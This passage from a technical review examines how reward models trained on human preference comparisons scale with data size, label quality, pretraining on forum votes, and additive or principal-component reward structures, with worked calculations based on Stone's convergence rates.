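In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used far more data, 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They counted the answer with more net votes as preferred, so each label pools the votes of many people, unlike one annotator's judgement. They trained language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one pass over these pairs and measured the Bradley-Terry log-loss on 12 test sets from other sources.

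| Tests | What the model has to do | Effect of more pairs on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Reject fluent answers that contain errors or miss the question | Fell as a power law for all three models |
| Objective | Prefer correct answers in mathematics, code and other subjects | Fell on all tests for the largest model, on a few for the middle one and on none for the smallest |
| Subjective | Predict the choices of chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | Soon levelled off, or rose |

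Stone's theorems are about learning the function that produced the labels. In the last row, forum voters produced the training labels and other judges produced the test labels, so even a perfect model of the voters could do badly. The result therefore doesn't prove that people's tastes can't be learned from more data.

Length is one known difference. Early in training, a model correctly predicted 82% of the forum pairs in which the longer answer had won, but only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. With more data, the first figure stayed about the same and the second rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pairs. The model therefore learned to rely less on length, which lowers its accuracy on any test whose judges like long answers.

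How much data seems to be enough can depend heavily on the judge. Wang and colleagues used versions of the largest model, saved at different points in training, to pick the best of 256 responses, then graded the results with two automated tests. On Alpaca Eval, where scores closely follow length, the best version was trained on 0.6 million pairs. On Arena Hard, where the judge is instructed to value concise answers, results kept improving up to 10 million pairs.

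Log-loss can rise when a model becomes more confident, even if its ranking doesn't change. Suppose a model doubles its predicted gap from 1 to 2 on a pair that people decide 73% to 27%. Its loss rises from 0.58 to 0.66. On an objective test, where the better answer always wins, the same change lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.13. Growing confidence could therefore push the losses on the two kinds of test in opposite directions, but it can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues found, for reasons they leave open, that more data still brought no improvement on the subjective tests after they refitted the scale of the scores and adjusted for style.

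Extrapolating these curves is risky. The largest model's training loss dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, and nobody could have predicted that drop from the smooth curve before it.

### More labels or better ones

The largest preference dataset found for this period has 40 million pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected them from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after checking. People checked a small part, and language models checked the rest, using the human-checked examples as a guide. Most of the growth in published datasets since 2022 has come from sources like these and forum votes, for which nobody paid an annotator to compare each pair.

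In an experiment with an earlier version of the dataset, Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve their starting model, while adding checked pairs kept raising its scores. About 290,000 pairs from the checked mixture were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

The final 8-billion-parameter model also predicted 77.3% of chatbot users' choices on a standard test, compared with 64.2% for the best earlier open model that outputs a score. This is further evidence that the flat curves in *WorldPM* came from a mismatch between voters and judges. Some of the 40 sources probably resemble the test much more than StackExchange does.

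One experiment measured the value of careful human labelling. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs, each under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels. The scores are averages over several benchmarks.

| Annotators' working conditions | Score |
|---|---|
| No new human checking | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
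| Also notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and strict instructions | 74.2 |

Models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the annotators began, so the first improvement may be due to chance. The last improvement is too large for that. It fits Xing's argument that annotators' attention can matter more than the number of labels, although a search engine gives annotators facts as well as a reason to look more carefully.

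Recording how strongly people agree also helps. On MultiPref, *ResponseRank* used agreement between annotators as a sign of a large reward gap and matched the benchmark score of ordinary Bradley-Terry training with about 30% fewer pairs. This may not reduce the total labelling work, since measuring agreement takes several judgements per pair. Response times were a poor signal on the same data, unlike in the experiment with tilted bars.

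There is little work from 2026 on how error falls with the number of human labels. Aouad and colleagues fitted a square-root-logarithmic law that year, but they used labels from a reward model, not people.

With the same settings in Stone's formula, Anthropic's 170,000 labels are enough for six coordinates, and fifteen million labels are enough for ten.

### Reading a dimension from a slope

We can also run the formula backwards and ask what dimension a measured learning curve implies. Suppose the squared error falls like $n^{-\gamma}$. If this is Stone's rate, then $\gamma = 2\beta/(2\beta+d)$, and solving for $d$ gives

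$$d = \frac{2\beta(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}.$$

With a slope of $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\beta = 2$, the effective dimension is $4 \times 0.8/0.2 = 16$. The same formula applies to excess log-loss when reward gaps are bounded.

The slope determines only the ratio $d/\beta$, and $\beta$ is unknown. The same slope gives a dimension of 8 if $\beta = 1$ and 32 if $\beta = 4$. Stone's label count depends on the same ratio, so a developer who trusts the slope can extrapolate the curve to predict label counts without knowing $d$.

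The slope is hard to trust because we first have to subtract the loss that even the true reward would incur. Suppose this irreducible loss is 0.58, and a model's total loss is 0.640 with 10,000 labels and 0.595 with 160,000. The table shows what we would infer from different guesses at the irreducible loss, with $\beta = 2$.

| Loss subtracted | Slope $\gamma$ | Inferred dimension |
|---|---|---|
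| 0 | 0.026 | 148 |
| 0.56 | 0.30 | 9 |
| 0.58 (correct) | 0.50 | 4 |
| 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.8 |

An error of 0.02 in the guess more than doubles the dimension, and subtracting nothing makes it 37 times too large.

A developer can measure the irreducible part of the error by scoring the predicted probabilities with squared error instead of log-loss. When the first response wins with probability $p$, a label has variance $p(1-p)$, and two randomly chosen people disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the irreducible squared error is half the disagreement rate. If two people disagree on 30% of the test pairs, it is 0.15. This measurement requires two independent labels on each test pair, which many datasets don't have. After the irreducible error is subtracted, the remaining error can still include a floor, for example from cyclic preferences, which flattens the slope just as the irreducible error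 does.

Suppose a model's errors in the reward gap have a typical size $e$, and are small and unrelated to the true gaps. The model ranks a pair wrongly only if the true gap is smaller than about $e$, and the share of such pairs is proportional to $e$. On these pairs the better response wins only slightly more than half the time, by a margin also proportional to $e$, so each mistake reduces agreement with people's labels only slightly. Since $e$ falls like $n^{-\gamma/2}$, the share of wrongly ranked pairs does too, while the shortfall in agreement with noisy labels falls like $n^{-\gamma}$. Accuracy may not follow either rule on a benchmark that leaves out close pairs.

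We can apply this to Anthropic's formula. At 80,000 labels and $10^{11}$ parameters, accuracy is 72% and rises by 0.015 for each unit of $\log n$. If no model could exceed 75%, the shortfall would be 0.03 and the local slope $0.015/0.03 = 0.5$, which implies a dimension of 4. If the limit were 80%, the slope would be 0.19 and the dimension 17. The formula doesn't include a limit, so it is compatible with either value.

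Even a reliable slope would not determine the structure of the reward. With $\beta = 2$, a slope of 0.5 could come from a reward with four inputs, an additive model with terms of four coordinates each, a composition whose hardest step has four inputs, or embeddings with an intrinsic dimension of four. It could also come from a harder class of functions if the true reward is one of the easier functions in it. Distinguishing these explanations would require fitting models with different structures to the same labels.

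### How many labels pretraining saves

A reward model can be trained on cheap comparisons before expensive ones. Wang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on three preference datasets, with and without first training them on the 15 million forum pairs. The table gives the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy in per cent, adjusted for style. The objective column is the average over eight tests.

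| Fine-tuning data | Objective tests, without → with forum pairs | Chatbot users' choices, without → with forum pairs |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 69.7 → 74.9 | 64.8 → 66.7 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 72.2 → 75.5 | 65.1 → 66.9 |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 78.1 → 79.0 | 68.1 → 68.9 |

With forum training, 7,000 pairs gave better results in both columns than 100,000 pairs without it, but didn't match 800,000. If the datasets were equally good, forum training would have replaced at least 93,000 labels in the first row. But trained annotators labelled HelpSteer2 and a GPT model labelled UltraFeedback, so part of the difference may come from label quality. Comparing larger and smaller samples of one dataset would measure the labels saved more cleanly.

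For a rough conversion, we can borrow the slope from Anthropic's formula, in which each extra percentage point costs nearly twice as many labels. The gains on chatbot users' choices are then worth multiplying the labels by 3.6, 3.4 and 1.7:

- 7,000 pairs do the work of about 25,000.
- 100,000 do the work of about 340,000.
- 800,000 do the work of about 1.4 million.

The slope comes from different models and a different test, so these figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. The relative saving should shrink as the fine-tuning dataset grows, because with enough labels the model can learn the same features directly.

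The gains on objective tests also depended on model size. With HelpSteer2, the average rose by 5.2 points for the largest model and by 2.6 for the 7-billion-parameter model. The largest model showed no consistent gain on safety tests. Some of the forum pairs may have trained it to treat harmless questions as suspect when they sound dangerous.

These savings are in paid labels. The total number of comparisons rose by 15 million, but voters had already supplied the extra ones for free. Other researchers have tried to do without annotators entirely. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Kakade and Zhang (2026) built comparisons from the beginnings and endings of web documents. Training on 11 million tokens of mathematical text (a token is a word or part of one) steadily raised scores on RewardBench. *WildReward* (2026) instead takes its training signal from users' ordinary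 conversations with chatbots.

However, Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring above 90 on RewardBench were not consistently better on seven newer benchmarks than those scoring around 80. A method that needs fewer labels to reach a given RewardBench score may therefore not need fewer in actual use.

### Is the reward a sum?

An additive reward can't describe people's preferences if each term depends only on the prompt or only on the response. The prompt terms cancel when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the best answer to one question would be the best answer to every question. Additivity is plausible only for features that relate the response to the prompt, such as relevance, or for an embedding computed from both.

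Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models*, ran into this cancellation when they built additive models for search results and recommendations. Their solution was to let the context change the weights. If $q$ is the context, such as the user's region, and $x_j$ is the $j$th feature of an item, the item's score is

$$\sum_j w_j(q)\,f_j(x_j).$$

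For a fixed context this is additive. Across contexts, each product is an interaction between the context and one feature of the item.

They compared the two forms on logs from the Chrome Web Store, using clicks and installations as labels. Each item had 15 features and each visit had three context features. On NDCG, a measure of ranking quality scaled here from 0 to 100, the top five results scored 34.9 with fixed weights and 39.9 with weights that depended on the context. The richer model therefore ranked items better than the additive one on the same labels. But the main comparison didn't include an unrestricted model, so we don't know whether interactions among the 15 item features matter too. Clicks on apps may also be a poor guide to judgements about text.

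The richer form need not be much harder to learn. Each weight $w_j(q)$ is a sum over the three context features, so each term involves at most two variables. With $\beta = 2$, this lowers Stone's exponent only from 4/5 to 2/3. Yatracos's theorem on products of one-variable functions suggests that an exponent of 4/5 may still be possible.

Some reward models for text have a similar form. ArmoRM scores a response on several attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, and adds up the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. In the comparison by Liu, Zeng and colleagues, it averaged 67.4 over seven benchmarks, while an ordinary reward model of about the same size averaged 69.1. The small difference suggests that using a weighted sum of attributes lowers performance only slightly, but the two models were trained on different data, so the comparison does not test additivity.

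The number of separate attributes may be small. HelpSteer2 rates each response on five attributes, but Wang and colleagues found that helpfulness, correctness and coherence behaved very similarly, as did complexity and verbosity, which both followed response length. The five ratings may contain little more than two kinds of information. This overlap makes the total easier to predict but the separate terms of an additive model harder to tell apart.

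In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a small number of directions in the embeddings themselves. They took 550,000 pairs of responses, some labelled by people and some by GPT models, and subtracted the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences varied most. Each direction serves as a simple linear reward. In a model with 2,048 coordinates, combining directions to predict preferences stopped improving accuracy at about 100 directions.

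If a reward were linear in 100 known directions, about 40,000 comparisons would reduce the squared error of its gaps to 0.01, compared with about 800,000 for all 2,048 coordinates. The first of two reasons to doubt that the result shows this much is that the directions hardly depend on what people prefer. Reversing every label would flip the sign of every difference, but principal component analysis would return the same directions. They describe how responses differ, and preferences enter only when someone chooses the signs and weights.

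Second, random directions also did well. A single linear reward trained on embeddings from the smaller of two reward models scored 73.3% on RewardBench. Weighting 100 principal directions separately for each type of task, using 15 labelled examples per type, raised this to 81.4%. Doing the same with 100 random directions gave 78.7%, two thirds of the gain. With the larger reward model, random directions gave no gain.

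Luo, Yang and colleagues found that the best weights differ between types of prompt. Ordinary chat relied mostly on the first few directions, while reasoning tasks relied on about the first 50. The weights for scientific rigour had a correlation of $-0.46$ with those for chat. A weight that changes with the prompt is an interaction, as in the Chrome Web Store model. Their experiments can't show whether a linear reward is sufficient, because they didn't fit a nonlinear one to the same labels.

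These interactions mattered less with better embeddings. For the larger reward model, which had 8 billion parameters instead of 2 billion, separate weights for each type of task raised accuracy only from 87.1% to 88.5%. This may be because a stronger network has already computed most of the interactions between prompt and response, so a fixed weighted sum of its features comes close to what people prefer.
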